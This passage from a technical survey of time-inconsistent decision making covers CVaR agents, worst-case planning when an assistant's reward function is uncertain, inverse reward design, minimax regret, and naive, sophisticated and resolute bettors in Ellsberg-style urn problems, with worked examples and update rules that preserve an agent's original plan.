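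In this example the agent still ends up with the right action. Godbout and Durand analyse a version with three actions in the first state, where the method also picks the wrong action. They use it to prove a more general limitation. The optimal action in the first state is different for each of the initial levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the agent reaches that state at level 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the level therefore cannot be optimal for all three initial levels.

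So no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level in that problem, whichever algorithm produces it. The result covers deterministic policies with a finite horizon, and it does not show how often the conflict arises in practice. But it removes the main advantage that the risk level seemed to have over accumulated reward. Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

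### Three CVaR agents in simulation

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three agents that differ only in how they use CVaR over time. The "fixed" agent applies static CVaR at the same level at every point. The "precommitted" agent chooses the best plan at the start and later adjusts its CVaR level to keep to that plan. The third agent uses nested CVaR.

The agents first face a decision problem at level 0.1. They can accept a sure loss of 4, or take a chance that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. In the second choice, they can take 0 or a gamble that pays −2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. At the start, the plan to gamble is worth 0.7 and the plan to take 0 is worth 0. After an unlucky first step, the fixed agent, still at level 0.1, values the gamble at −2 and abandons the plan. The precommitted agent raises its level to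 1, because the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly this branch, and gambles.

Gagne and Dayan then add a loss of 5 that an agent can reach only through several unlikely steps. The probability of this loss is 0.001 at the second choice and therefore 0.0001 at the start. This barely affects the fixed and precommitted agents. The nested agent, however, carries the loss back through each stage without reducing it for its low probability, so it values the risky start at −5 and accepts the sure loss of 4 instead.

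In a larger simulation, the agents move through a grid, starting in the top left corner. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling off the bottom gives −15. An agent may slip down a row on any move, and this happens twice as often on moves to the right as on moves to the left. At CVaR level 0.18, the nested agent leaves on the left at once. The fixed agent heads for the right exit but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The precommitted agent keeps heading for the right exit even from the bottom row, although an agent that started there at the same CVaR level would try to leave on the left. At much lower or higher levels, the three agents behave more alike.

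Gagne and Dayan computed the precommitted policy in the grid with the method of Chow and colleagues, using 21 risk levels. Two years later, Hau and colleagues published their counterexample to that method, so the policy may not be the best one under static CVaR. The short problem shows the same three patterns of behaviour, and readers can check its values by hand without relying on that method.

Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR models to the choices of 792 participants in a two-stage task. For about 40% of them, a risk-averse model fitted better than one based on means. But the task is so simple that all three CVaR variants lead to equivalent results, so we can't tell from these data which variant people resemble. Gagne and Dayan suggest using the grid as a basis for experiments that could distinguish them.

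## Worst-case planning when the reward function is uncertain

An agent may know exactly how its actions affect the world and still not know which results are good. An assistant that is unsure what its user wants is in this position. Grand-Clément models the problem as a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities and a reward function $r$ that could be any member of a set $\mathcal R$. The agent looks for a policy that solves

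$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R} R(\pi,r),$$

where $R(\pi,r)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ if the reward function is $r$. This is the maxmin rule with reward functions in place of probability distributions. Finding the best plan is easier than when the transition probabilities are uncertain, but the agent may still reject that plan later.

### Why this case is easier

Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, with later times discounted. Let $\bar r(s,a)$ be the expected reward for doing so. Then

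$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a).$$

The return is linear in the reward function $r$ because the frequencies $\mu^\pi$ depend on the policy and the known transition probabilities but not on $r$. The probability of a path is a product of several transition probabilities, so the return is not linear in them.

A policy can affect the return only through these frequencies. For any policy with memory, there is a stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, that produces the same frequencies. Grand-Clément concludes that a stationary policy is optimal for any closed and bounded set $\mathcal R$, rectangular or not. The policy may have to randomise. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and either the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. An agent that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0. An agent that tosses a fair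 coin at each step to choose its action has an expected return of 5 under both hypotheses if $\gamma=0.9$.

If the agent has a finite list of hypotheses $r_1,\dots,r_K$, it can find the best policy with a linear program:

$$\max_{\mu,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\bar r_i(s,a)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,K,\quad \mu\in\mathcal Q.$$

Here $\mathcal Q$ is the set of state-action frequencies that some policy can produce. Linear constraints describe it, because the frequency of each state must match how often the agent starts there or arrives there. The solution's policy chooses each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the state's total frequency. The problem is NP-hard in general when there are two candidate transition models instead of two reward functions. If both rewards and transitions are uncertain, Grand-Clément's positive results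 require a rectangular set.

### An assistant with two hypotheses

An agent may not want to follow a stationary optimal policy, even though the policy is easy to carry out. Suppose a user cares about only one of two tasks, sorting files or answering letters, and their assistant does not know which. In the morning the assistant can only sort files. In the afternoon it can answer letters (action B) or spend half its time on each task (action C). Rewards are undiscounted.

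| | User wants files | User wants letters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Afternoon, action B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Afternoon, action C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole day with B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole day with C | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If $b$ is the probability of choosing B, the linear program maximises $t$ subject to $t\le 3-b$ and $t\le 1+b$. The solution is $b=1$ and $t=2$, so the assistant plans to answer letters in the afternoon.

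At noon the assistant solves the problem again for the remaining reward. B now has a worst case of 0 and C a worst case of 1, and randomising between them does no better than C. The assistant therefore picks C, which lowers the guaranteed total for the day from 2 to 1.

The bettor with the urn changed her mind after an announcement, but the assistant changes its mind without learning anything new, only because it stops counting the morning's reward. An agent that maximises expected reward can safely ignore what it has already earned, because this adds the same amount to the expected total of every remaining action. The assistant's morning work adds 2 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, which changes the hypothesis under which each action does worst. By leaving out this reward at noon, the assistant ignores the hedge that the sorted files provide.

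The remedy is to include the reward accumulated under each hypothesis, here 2 and 0, in the state. The assistant then compares totals of 2 and 2 for B with 3 and 1 for C, and keeps to B. A CVaR agent also stores its accumulated reward, but the assistant needs one number for each hypothesis. It does not have to observe any rewards, because it can calculate them under each hypothesis from the actions it has taken.

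The agent can also keep to the plan by putting weights on the hypotheses and maximising expected reward. Grand-Clément proves that if the set of reward functions is convex, the maximum over policies and the minimum over reward functions can be swapped. Adding every weighted average of the hypotheses makes the set convex without changing any policy's worst case. So there are weights for which the maxmin policy also has the highest expected reward. In the assistant's problem, any weight of at least 1/2 on letters works, and an assistant that puts more than 1/2 on letters and maximises expected reward picks B both in the morning and at noon. But such weights may leave the agent indifferent. In the one-state example the weights are equal, so every policy has the same expected return, and maximising it gives the agent no reason to toss a coin.

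The maxmin rule can also rank two options equally when it should not. If another afternoon task yielded 1 to a user who wants files and 2 to one who wants letters, it would guarantee a total of 2, the same as B, even though it is better than B under the first hypothesis. Grand-Clément treats each hypothesis as a separate objective and shows that at least one maxmin policy avoids this defect, though others may not.

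### When the hedge lies on another branch

Accumulated reward is not always enough. An example by Grand-Clément reduces to two hypotheses and a single decision, which the agent makes in state 1 or state 2. In state 1, the best action gives a reward of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. In state 2, a safe action gives 0 under both, and a risky action gives −1 under the first and 1 under the second.

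An agent that is certain to start in state 2 plays safe. Suppose instead that it starts in each state with probability 1/2. Always playing safe in state 2 then gives an expected return of 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while always taking the risk gives 0 under the first and 1/2 under the second. The best policy takes the risk half the time, for an expected return of 1/4 under both hypotheses.

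Grand-Clément uses the example to show that there may be no single policy that is optimal for every starting distribution, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one. The example also shows time inconsistency. Before the agent learns where it will start, it plans to randomise in state 2, but once it is there, it plays safe. A record of past rewards cannot help it keep to its plan, because it has earned nothing yet. It would have to remember what it would have earned in state 1.

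### When the agent sees its rewards

The policies considered so far may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. In the one-state example, an agent that sees its rewards can do better by choosing at random once, learning which action is rewarded, and taking that action from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$ its expected return is $0.5+9=9.5$, compared with 5 for an agent that tosses a coin at every step.

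Grand-Clément shows that this advantage disappears in the worst case if the set of reward functions is convex. The set then includes a hypothesis under which both actions give a reward of 1/2 and every policy returns 5. An agent that explores still gets 9.5 under the two original hypotheses and never gets less than 5, so it does at least as well as the coin-tosser under every hypothesis. But the maxmin rule ranks the two agents equally, because it compares policies only by their worst-case return. An agent that follows the rule may therefore have no reason to learn what its user wants, even when learning would not reduce its return.

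In the assistant's problem, seeing the morning's reward would remove the inconsistency. A reward of 2 means the user wants files, so C is better, and a reward of 0 means she wants letters, so B is better. The assistant would plan to choose accordingly and would still prefer that plan at noon, because only one hypothesis would remain.

### What a rectangular set of rewards assumes

A set of reward functions is rectangular if it contains every combination of the rewards that its members assign to different states. For the assistant, this means the user might want letters in the morning and files in the afternoon. The worst-case total for B then falls from 2 to 0, while the total for C stays at 1. The assistant picks C from the start and never switches.

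This assumption poorly describes one person with settled wants. As with the coin of fixed bias, the rectangular set removes the link between the two steps, so the assistant gives up B even though B yields a total of 2 under either hypothesis. The assumption would be reasonable if the assistant served a different person in the afternoon.

### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had to choose between a rectangular and a non-rectangular worst case for robot planning. They observe that a designer writes a reward function with particular training environments in mind, so their robot treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by her true standards. If the training maps contain grass and dirt but no lava, her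 function provides no evidence about how bad lava is.

The robot draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior distribution and plans for the worst one. If $w$ stands for the weights in a sampled function and $\phi(s_t)$ for the features of the state at step $t$, the worst case can take two forms:

$$\min_w\sum_t w^\top\phi(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_t\min_w w^\top\phi(s_t).$$

The first formulation applies one reward function to the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the problem is then no longer an ordinary MDP and suggest linear programming. The second formulation is rectangular. They recognise that it is more conservative because the worst reward function may differ from step to step.

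In a preliminary comparison, the rectangular version was nevertheless substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the robot has only a limited sample of reward functions. Suppose some sampled functions penalise lava and others penalise a second unfamiliar terrain, but none penalises both. Only the rectangular version counts both dangers on a path that crosses both terrains. This is a practical argument for rectangularity, since the extra pessimism can make up for hypotheses missing from the list. The argument does not apply to the assistant, whose list is complete.

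Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss whether the robot would keep to its path if it replanned along the way. It would with the rectangular version, because the minimum at each state acts as an ordinary reward, but it might not with the non-rectangular version, for the same reason as the assistant.

They do discuss a closely related problem. Adding a constant to every option's reward under one hypothesis doesn't change which option is better under that hypothesis, but it can change the worst-case choice. If one action is encoded as worth 0 under every hypothesis, the robot will take it unless the alternative is better under all of them. The robot therefore needs a reference point, and average features from training worked best in their tests. The assistant's reversal at noon has the same structure, because dropping the morning's reward lowers every total under the files hypothesis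 by 2 but doesn't change the totals under the other hypothesis.

Worst-case planning also led the robot to avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the designer would need to answer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) adds such questions. A person compares candidate reward functions in batches of environments, and the agent updates its beliefs after each answer. Meanwhile, the agent plans cautiously, using either the lowest sampled reward in each state or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

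Both methods evaluate each state separately, so they do not account for hedges between states. If the assistant gives its hypotheses equal weight, B and C have the same expected reward in the afternoon, but B's afternoon reward has a variance of 1 and C's has a variance of 0, so the penalty favours C. Over the whole day, however, B has a variance of 0 and C has a variance of 1. The difference between measuring variance state by state and measuring it over the whole day shrinks as the answers narrow down the true reward function. Liampas does not address the consistency of plans.

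### Minimax regret

A maxmin agent may give up a lot of return under one reward function to gain a little under a worse one. An alternative is minimax regret, which chooses the policy whose largest regret across the possible reward functions is smallest. A policy's regret under a reward function is the best policy's return under that function minus its own. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies this rule to MDPs with uncertain rewards.

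They rejected solving the problem stage by stage because it would let an adversary set the rewards independently at each stage. Their method instead holds the reward function fixed over time. A linear program finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, and a second program finds the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. The method adds this function to the list and repeats until the largest regret no longer exceeds what the first program allowed for. The second program contains a binary variable for each state and action, so exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, also starts from the intractability of minimax regret and builds on an algorithm that lists the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function.

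Regan and Boutilier say that the maxmin rule, unlike regret, decomposes over stages. With uncertain rewards, this is true only if the set of possible reward functions is rectangular, as it is in their experiments, where each reward has its own upper and lower bound. The lower bounds then form a single reward function that is worst for every policy. A maxmin agent can plan with that function and will never have reason to change its plan. Under minimax regret no such function exists, because the adversary picks low rewards where the agent goes and high rewards where a rival policy would have gone.

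The agent uses regret mainly to decide what to ask the user. It asks yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward exceeds some value, and concentrates on rewards that matter to its current policy or to the rival. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy with no regret, although about two thirds of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a problem of allocating computing resources, it asked about 12% of the unknown rewards, while a similar method based on the maxmin rule asked about 68%.

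The agent asks these questions before it acts, and Regan and Boutilier do not examine whether it would still choose the same policy if it recomputed partway through. In the assistant's original problem, it would. The best possible total is 3 if the user wants files and 2 if she wants letters, so B has regrets of 1 and 0, and C has regrets of 0 and 1. The assistant tosses a coin between them. It does the same if it recomputes at noon, because the morning's reward is the same under every plan and cancels out of the regret.

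The inconsistency returns if the assistant has a choice in the morning. Suppose it could answer a few early letters instead of sorting files, for a reward of 0 if the user wants files and 1 if she wants letters. The best total reward for the day is now 3 under either hypothesis. The plan with the smallest maximum regret is to sort files in the morning and answer letters in the afternoon, with a regret of 1 either way. At noon, an assistant that counts only the afternoon's regret tosses a coin again, which raises the maximum regret for the day to 1.5. To keep to the plan, it has to add the regret from the morning's choice under each hypothesis to the afternoon's regret.

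### Rectangular sets of utility functions

Liu, Chen and Xu (2021) address time consistency directly in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*. Their decision maker, an investor for example, knows the probabilities but has only partial information about her own utility function, such as a rough estimate or her answers to questions about which gambles she prefers. She considers every utility function that fits this information and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected sum of utilities over all stages.

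In Liu and colleagues' main model, the set of possible utility functions may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the worst-case function may differ after each history. They prove that such a set is rectangular, by which they mean that taking the worst case over whole sequences of utility functions gives the same value as taking it stage by stage. Under further technical conditions, the decision maker can plan backwards, and her optimal policy remains optimal at every later stage.

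They also study a model in which the utility function for each stage must be the same whatever happened earlier. The optimal policy can fail to stay optimal in this model, even if the functions for different stages vary independently. At the start, there is one worst-case function for each stage, but when the decision maker recomputes later, the worst-case function may depend on the history she has reached. The example with a random starting state works the same way. It has only one stage, so there are no links between stages to remove, but the two starting states share one unknown reward function.

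Liu and colleagues defend history-dependent utility by arguing that preferences respond to circumstances. People valued masks differently in 2020, for instance, and investors tolerate more volatility in a rising market. This is a good reason to let utility vary with history, but a weaker one for letting the unknown part vary independently across histories, as their rectangular set does. An investor may be more cautious after losses than after gains and still have one underlying attitude to risk, so by learning about it in one case she would learn something about the other. For the model without history dependence, Liu and colleagues compute the policy for the whole tree at once with a single mixed-integer program. This method finds the plan that is best at the outset but gives the investor no reason to follow that plan later.

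## What a time-inconsistent agent does without commitment

If an agent prefers one plan now and will prefer another later, its preferences alone do not determine what it will do. Epstein and Schneider give this as a reason to assume dynamic consistency, because a theory without it needs a further assumption about how the agent resolves the conflict. Decision theorists usually make one of three such assumptions.

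A *naive* agent takes the first step of whichever plan looks best now, replans at the next step, and never expects to change its mind. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually follow. Robert Strotz proposed this in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) extends the idea to agents whose preferences reverse because of ambiguity. A *resolute* agent carries out its original plan even when a fresh evaluation would favour another. Mark Machina in 1989 and Edward McClennen in 1990 defended versions of this for choices with known odds.

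### Three bettors and one urn

Before the announcement, the bettor with the urn values the plan to bet on blue at 2/3 and the plan to bet on red at 1/2, but after "not green" she prefers red. If she is resolute, she still bets on blue. If she is naive or sophisticated, she bets on red, though the naive bettor did not expect to. The value of commitment is the ex ante value of the best plan minus the ex ante value of the plan the agent will actually carry out. If she bets on red, it is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

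Naive and sophisticated bettors act differently once they have a decision to make before the news. Siniscalchi's main example adds such a decision, which in this urn amounts to letting the bettor trade her later choice of colour for a safe ticket that pays 1/2 on red, 1/2 on blue and 1 on green. In the worst case, with 45 blue balls, the ticket is worth 7/12.

| Bettor | Before the news | After "not green" | Ex ante value of the result |
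|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the ticket, intending to bet on blue | Bets on red | 1/2 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the ticket | Has nothing to choose | 7/12 |
| Resolute | Declines the ticket, intending to bet on blue | Bets on blue | 2/3 |

If green pays 0 in every case, no bettor's preferences reverse. All three then decline the ticket, worth 1/4, and bet on red, worth 1/3.

Siniscalchi shows that sophistication can be identified from how a person ranks whole decision trees at the start, so there is no need to describe her as several "selves" playing a game against each other, as economists often do. If the bettor would like the red bet removed but would not mind losing the blue one, she must expect to choose red and wish she would not. A naive bettor would mind losing the blue bet because she expects to choose it. Siniscalchi adds that a sophisticated bettor would welcome a rule against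 betting on red, although she knows she will dislike the rule once she hears "not green".

A penalty may work in place of a rule. If she can't randomise, any penalty above 1/15 for betting on red after the news makes her bet on blue, so she never incurs it. At exactly 1/15 she is indifferent after "not green", but she still expects to bet on blue because Siniscalchi's version of sophistication breaks such ties in favour of the earlier preference. The tie-breaking matters because Siniscalchi proves that if an agent's later indifference between two actions always implied earlier indifference between them, then under mild conditions the agent would have to be dynamically consistent, which would rule out the Ellsberg preferences in this tree.

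Letting the bettor toss a coin after the news to choose between red and blue also helps. The foreseen plan is then worth 7/12, the same as the safe ticket, and the value of commitment falls to 1/12.

Agents who know all the probabilities can face the same problem. In the coin problem with conditional value at risk at level 1/2, the plan to gamble is worth 5 beforehand, but the agent will later take the sure 4, so commitment is worth 1 to her. The "fixed" agent in Gagne and Dayan's short problem loses 0.7 in this way, because what it does is worth that much less than the plan it starts with.

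### Paying not to hear the news

The sophisticated bettor bets on blue if she must choose a colour without hearing the announcement, and that bet is worth 2/3 to her. If she hears the announcement first, she bets on red, which is worth 1/2. She would therefore pay up to 1/6 to avoid hearing it, or up to 1/12 if she has a coin to toss, even though the news is free and accurate. The naive bettor sees no harm in listening. The resolute bettor loses nothing by listening, because she bets on blue either way.

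In *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), Siniscalchi argues that it is misleading to call this aversion to information. The two options differ both in what the bettor will know and in which preferences will govern her choice. To isolate her attitude to information, we would have to let her commit in both cases. She could then commit to ignoring the news, so the news could never make her worse off.

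In the urn problem, the news has no value even to an agent who can commit. Siniscalchi therefore changes the example so that the news is valuable with commitment. In terms of this urn, suppose the bettor chooses between a ticket that pays 1 on red or green and a ticket that pays 1 on blue alone. Without news, she takes the first ticket, which is worth 1/2. With news and commitment, she can plan to take the blue ticket after "not green" and the first ticket after "green". This plan pays on blue or green, so it is worth 2/3, and the news is worth 1/6. Without commitment, she will take the first ticket whatever she hears, which is again worth 1/2, so the news has no value to her.

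In another of Siniscalchi's examples, an agent without commitment still gains from information, but much less than it could. The agent sees a signal, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and then guesses whether the truth is $\alpha$ or $\beta$. A right guess is worth 1. The prior set consists of two models and all mixtures of them. With Siniscalchi's parameter set to 0.1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Signal and truth | First model | Second model |
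|---|---|---|
| Both $\alpha$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both $\beta$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Signal $\alpha$, truth $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Signal $\beta$, truth $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The signal is right with probability 0.8 under every prior, so the plan to follow it is worth 0.8. Either guess without the signal is worth 0.1. But once the agent sees $\alpha$, the guess $\alpha$ has a worst case of 0, because the signal $\alpha$ is always wrong under the second model. The guess $\beta$ has a worst case of 1/9, so the agent guesses $\beta$. By the same reasoning, it guesses $\alpha$ after seeing $\beta$. The agent therefore always guesses against the signal, and this plan is worth 0.2. Compared with guessing without the signal, seeing it adds 0.7 with commitment and 0.1 without.

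Siniscalchi's agent cannot randomise. If it could, it would toss a coin with or without the signal and get a value of 0.5 in both cases, so the signal would be worth nothing to an agent without commitment.

Siniscalchi's distinction between information and commitment explains these cases well, but they remain strange because nothing outside the agent prevents commitment. The bettor can still bet on blue after learning "not green", and she pays to avoid the news only because she knows that she will not want to make that bet once she hears it.

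### When every observation makes the agent less certain

In the urn example, one possible announcement, "green", settles both bets. Under dilation, every possible observation widens the range of a probability, as in the games against the bookie. Seidenfeld and Wasserman wrote about dilation in 1993, and Grünwald and Halpern illustrate it with Peter Walley's example of two tosses of a coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way.

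Suppose each toss, taken alone, lands heads with probability 1/2. Let $x$ be the probability that both land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Then

$$P(\text{second heads}\mid\text{first heads})=2x,\qquad P(\text{second heads}\mid\text{first tails})=1-2x.$$

Before the first toss, the agent knows that the second will land heads with probability exactly 1/2. After the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever side came up. Under every distribution in the set, the two conditional probabilities, $2x$ and $1-2x$, average 1/2, but the agent doesn't know how the first result bears on the second. If the agent wants heads on the second toss, the worst case after heads is a coin that always alternates and the worst case after tails is a coin that always repeats, and no single coin can do both.

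Grünwald and Halpern consider the wider range reasonable in examples like this, and trace the trouble to its combination with the worst-case rule. A ticket that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads is worth 1/2 to a maxmin agent beforehand and 0 after either result. If someone is going to offer 0.05 for the ticket after the first toss, an agent who has seen the result will accept. A sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to 0.45 not to see it. (If the agent may instead choose heads or tails after the first toss, it can toss a coin of its own to choose, and dilation then costs it nothing.)

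A rectangular set never dilates a probability. With such a set, the lowest probability of an event before the news is a weighted average of its lowest probabilities after each possible result. An average can't be higher than all the numbers that go into it, so after at least one result the lower end of the range does not fall.

### The exploitation argument

A naive agent can do worse than one who pays to avoid news. Suppose the bettor owns $f$, the bet on red or green. Before the announcement, a trader offers to swap it for $g$, the bet on blue or green. She values $g$ more highly by 1/6, so she pays 0.15 to swap. If the announcement is "not green", she then values $f$ more highly by 1/15, so she pays another 0.06 to swap back.

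| Ball | If she keeps $f$ | If she trades |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.79 |
| Blue | 0 | −0.21 |
| Green | 1 | 0.85 |

She ends up worse off than if she had kept $f$, whatever the colour of the ball. The trader doesn't need to know anything she doesn't, and can charge her up to 1/6 if the ball is green and up to 7/30 in total if it is not.

As an argument against her preferences, this needs five premises:

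1. Before the announcement, the agent prefers $g$ to $f$.
2. After "not green", it prefers $f$ to $g$, whatever it planned earlier and whatever green would have paid.
3. It accepts any trade that gives it something it now prefers, after the fee, without considering what it will trade later.
4. A trader is able to offer both swaps.
5. It is irrational to end up worse off in every state than if one had done nothing.

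The sophisticated bettor rejects the third premise. She foresees that if she swaps $f$ for $g$ she will pay to swap back, so she declines the first trade. The trader gets nothing, but the bettor is left with $f$ although she would prefer $g$.

Some traders can still exploit her. Suppose she owns $g$ at the start and learns that someone will offer her the swap to $f$ for 0.06 if the ball is not green. She knows she would accept. By her current valuation, the offer lowers the value of her position from 2/3 to 0.45, so she would pay up to about 0.22 to prevent it. If she pays, she ends up with $g$ less the payment, which is worse in every state than paying nothing and refusing the swap when it is offered.

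Siniscalchi regards naivety as a form of bounded rationality because, unlike sophistication, it can lead to strictly dominated choices. That contrast holds only if we compare the sophisticated agent's choice with plans she would follow. There is also a plan that she could physically carry out but would not follow, and it gives her $g$ for free. Whether the fifth premise counts against her therefore depends on whether a plan is available to an agent who knows she will abandon it.

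The resolute bettor rejects the second premise, at least as a guide to action. She pays 0.15 for $g$ and refuses to swap back, so she has paid only once and still thinks $g$ at that price is better than $f$. Her refusal can mean that she overrides a preference for $f$, or that after "not green" she takes the lost payment on green into account and still prefers $g$. Either way, her behaviour violates consequentialism. An agent that uses the rectangular hull rejects the first premise, since it prefers $f$ from the start.

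### Do the anomalies count against ambiguity aversion?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue from problems of this kind that the Ellsberg choices are a mistake. Accepting those choices as rational, they say, means also accepting behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or caring about sunk costs. They think the choices come from a habit that serves people well when an opponent can manipulate the odds, but that people misapply to an urn nobody can tamper with.

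Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) borrow their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, an earlier version of the essay. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision that adds no new facts. Many people judge two events happening together to be more likely than one of them alone, but are embarrassed once someone explains the error. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect an Ellsberg bettor to be just as embarrassed when she sees what her choices imply in a decision tree.

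Their sunk-cost example is an objection to the resolute agent. In the urn case, suppose green pays 1 if the bettor spends 0.3 in advance and nothing otherwise. After the announcement she bets on red or blue as before. If she spends the money and bets on blue, her plan is worth 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37. If she saves it, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 1/3, so she spends it. After "not green" she bets on blue, although she would have bet on red if she had saved the money. The bets available to her are the same in both cases, because she can't recover the money and green can no longer pay.

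This violates consequentialism, but "sunk cost" is a slightly unfair name for it. In the familiar sunk cost fallacy, people keep spending because they have already spent so much. The bettor, however, would bet on blue once green pays 1, whether she had paid 0.3 for the green payoff or received it as a gift.

Siniscalchi accepts the test but thinks that Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply it at the wrong point. He would give the bettor as much time as she wants to reconsider, and only then ask how she ought to act. If her preferences before and after the news still conflict, the conflict is, in his view, a fact about her, and its existence is no objection to how she copes with it. He thinks the demand for dynamic consistency reflects a taste in models and that no general principle of rationality requires it.

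They also disagree about whether it makes sense to want commitment here. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes is guarding against an urge with a physical basis, while a set of priors is a mental construct that the agent can revise if she dislikes its results. Siniscalchi answers that the bettor's preferences are what matter, and a formula only represents them. If the bettor disliked her preference for red after "not green", she could drop the formula that led her to it. If she keeps the preference after reflection, she has as much reason to guard against it as the smoker has to guard against her urge.

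This reply defends the sophisticated bettor against the charge of confusion. It is less convincing as a defence of her preferences, because it assumes she would keep them on reflection, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt. Whether she would is partly an empirical question. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite experiments in which people made the error about combined events much less often when they could earn a little money for correct answers or could consult each other. In a comparable test for the urn, people would have to see the whole tree, including the fee they would pay to avoid the news, and then say whether they still wanted to bet as before.

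Siniscalchi is less willing to defend the resolute agent. He worries that the same news can appear to remove ambiguity in one tree but not in another, although most theorists think ambiguity depends on what the agent knows. The sunk-cost example does not trouble him much, because an agent who gives up consequentialism is supposed to let her later preferences depend on the rest of the tree.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories do not explain the Ellsberg choices as rational. But he thinks a rational agent facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and that what counts as robust depends on the context. Such an agent may legitimately violate the usual requirements of consistency between choices. If he is right, the resolute bettor can rationally let her choice after "not green"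 depend on what green would have paid.

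## Update rules that preserve the original plan

After learning "not green", the resolute bettor bets on blue even if she would prefer red under prior-by-prior updating. A different update rule could remove this conflict by making her prefer blue when she has to choose. Because her prior set is not rectangular, any such rule must violate consequentialism. Under one family of rules, her ranking of red and blue depends on her plan and the options she had. Under another, it depends on what green would have paid.

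### Keeping only the priors that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep both the maxmin rule and Bayes' rule, but they apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors. Suppose an agent has chosen a plan $h$ and then observes $x$. A prior supports $h$ if no feasible plan that differs from $h$ only after $x$ has a higher expected utility under that prior:

$$\mathcal S=\{P\in\mathcal P:\ E_P[u(h)]\ge E_P[u(k)]\ \text{ for every feasible } k \text{ that agrees with } h \text{ outside } x\}.$$

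Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a rule of this kind preserves the plan exactly when the updated set contains the update of some supporting prior $R$ and no member of the set gives $h$ a lower expected utility than $R$ does. The condition is sufficient because the worst case of any alternative $k$ is at most the expected utility of $k$ under $R$, which is at most the expected utility of $h$ under $R$, and that equals the worst case of $h$.

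In the urn example, the plan is $g$, the bet on blue or green, and the alternative that agrees with it on green is $f$. A prior supports $g$ if it makes blue at least as likely as red, which requires at least 30 blue balls. The largest updated set that meets the condition comes from the priors with 30 to 45 blue balls. The probability of blue after "not green" then lies between 1/2 and 3/5. This makes $g$ worth 1/2 and $f$ worth 2/5, so she bets on blue as planned and has no reason to pay to avoid the announcement.

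If green pays 0, her plan is to bet on red, and the same rule keeps a different part of the prior set.

| | Green pays 1 | Green pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Bet on blue | Bet on red |
| Blue balls in the priors she keeps | 30 to 45 | 15 to 30 |
| Value of red after "not green" | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Value of blue after "not green" | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Maximum-likelihood updating would also preserve the plan if green pays 1, because it keeps only the urn with 45 blue balls. It keeps the same urn if green pays 0, but in that case she switches from red to blue.

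Both columns include the urn with exactly 30 blue balls, so the bettor could keep that prior alone and follow both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this no longer works if we add a third option. In this example, it pays 4/7 on red or blue and the usual amount on green. Neither plan changes, because beforehand the new option is worth 9/14 if green pays 1, compared with 2/3 for $g$, and 2/7 if green pays 0, compared with 1/3 for red. But to stay with blue after "not green", the bettor must give blue a probability of at least 4/7, which requires at least 40 blue balls. To stay with red in the other version, she must give red a probability of at least 4/7, which requires at most 22 blue balls, so no prior supports both plans.

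The new option changes her updated beliefs even though she never chooses it. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any rule that preserves every optimal plan and leaves the agent with maxmin preferences over the remaining outcomes must depend on the feasible options. Such a rule can avoid depending on which of several equally good plans the agent picked, but in one of their examples the agent must then discard all but one of its updated distributions.

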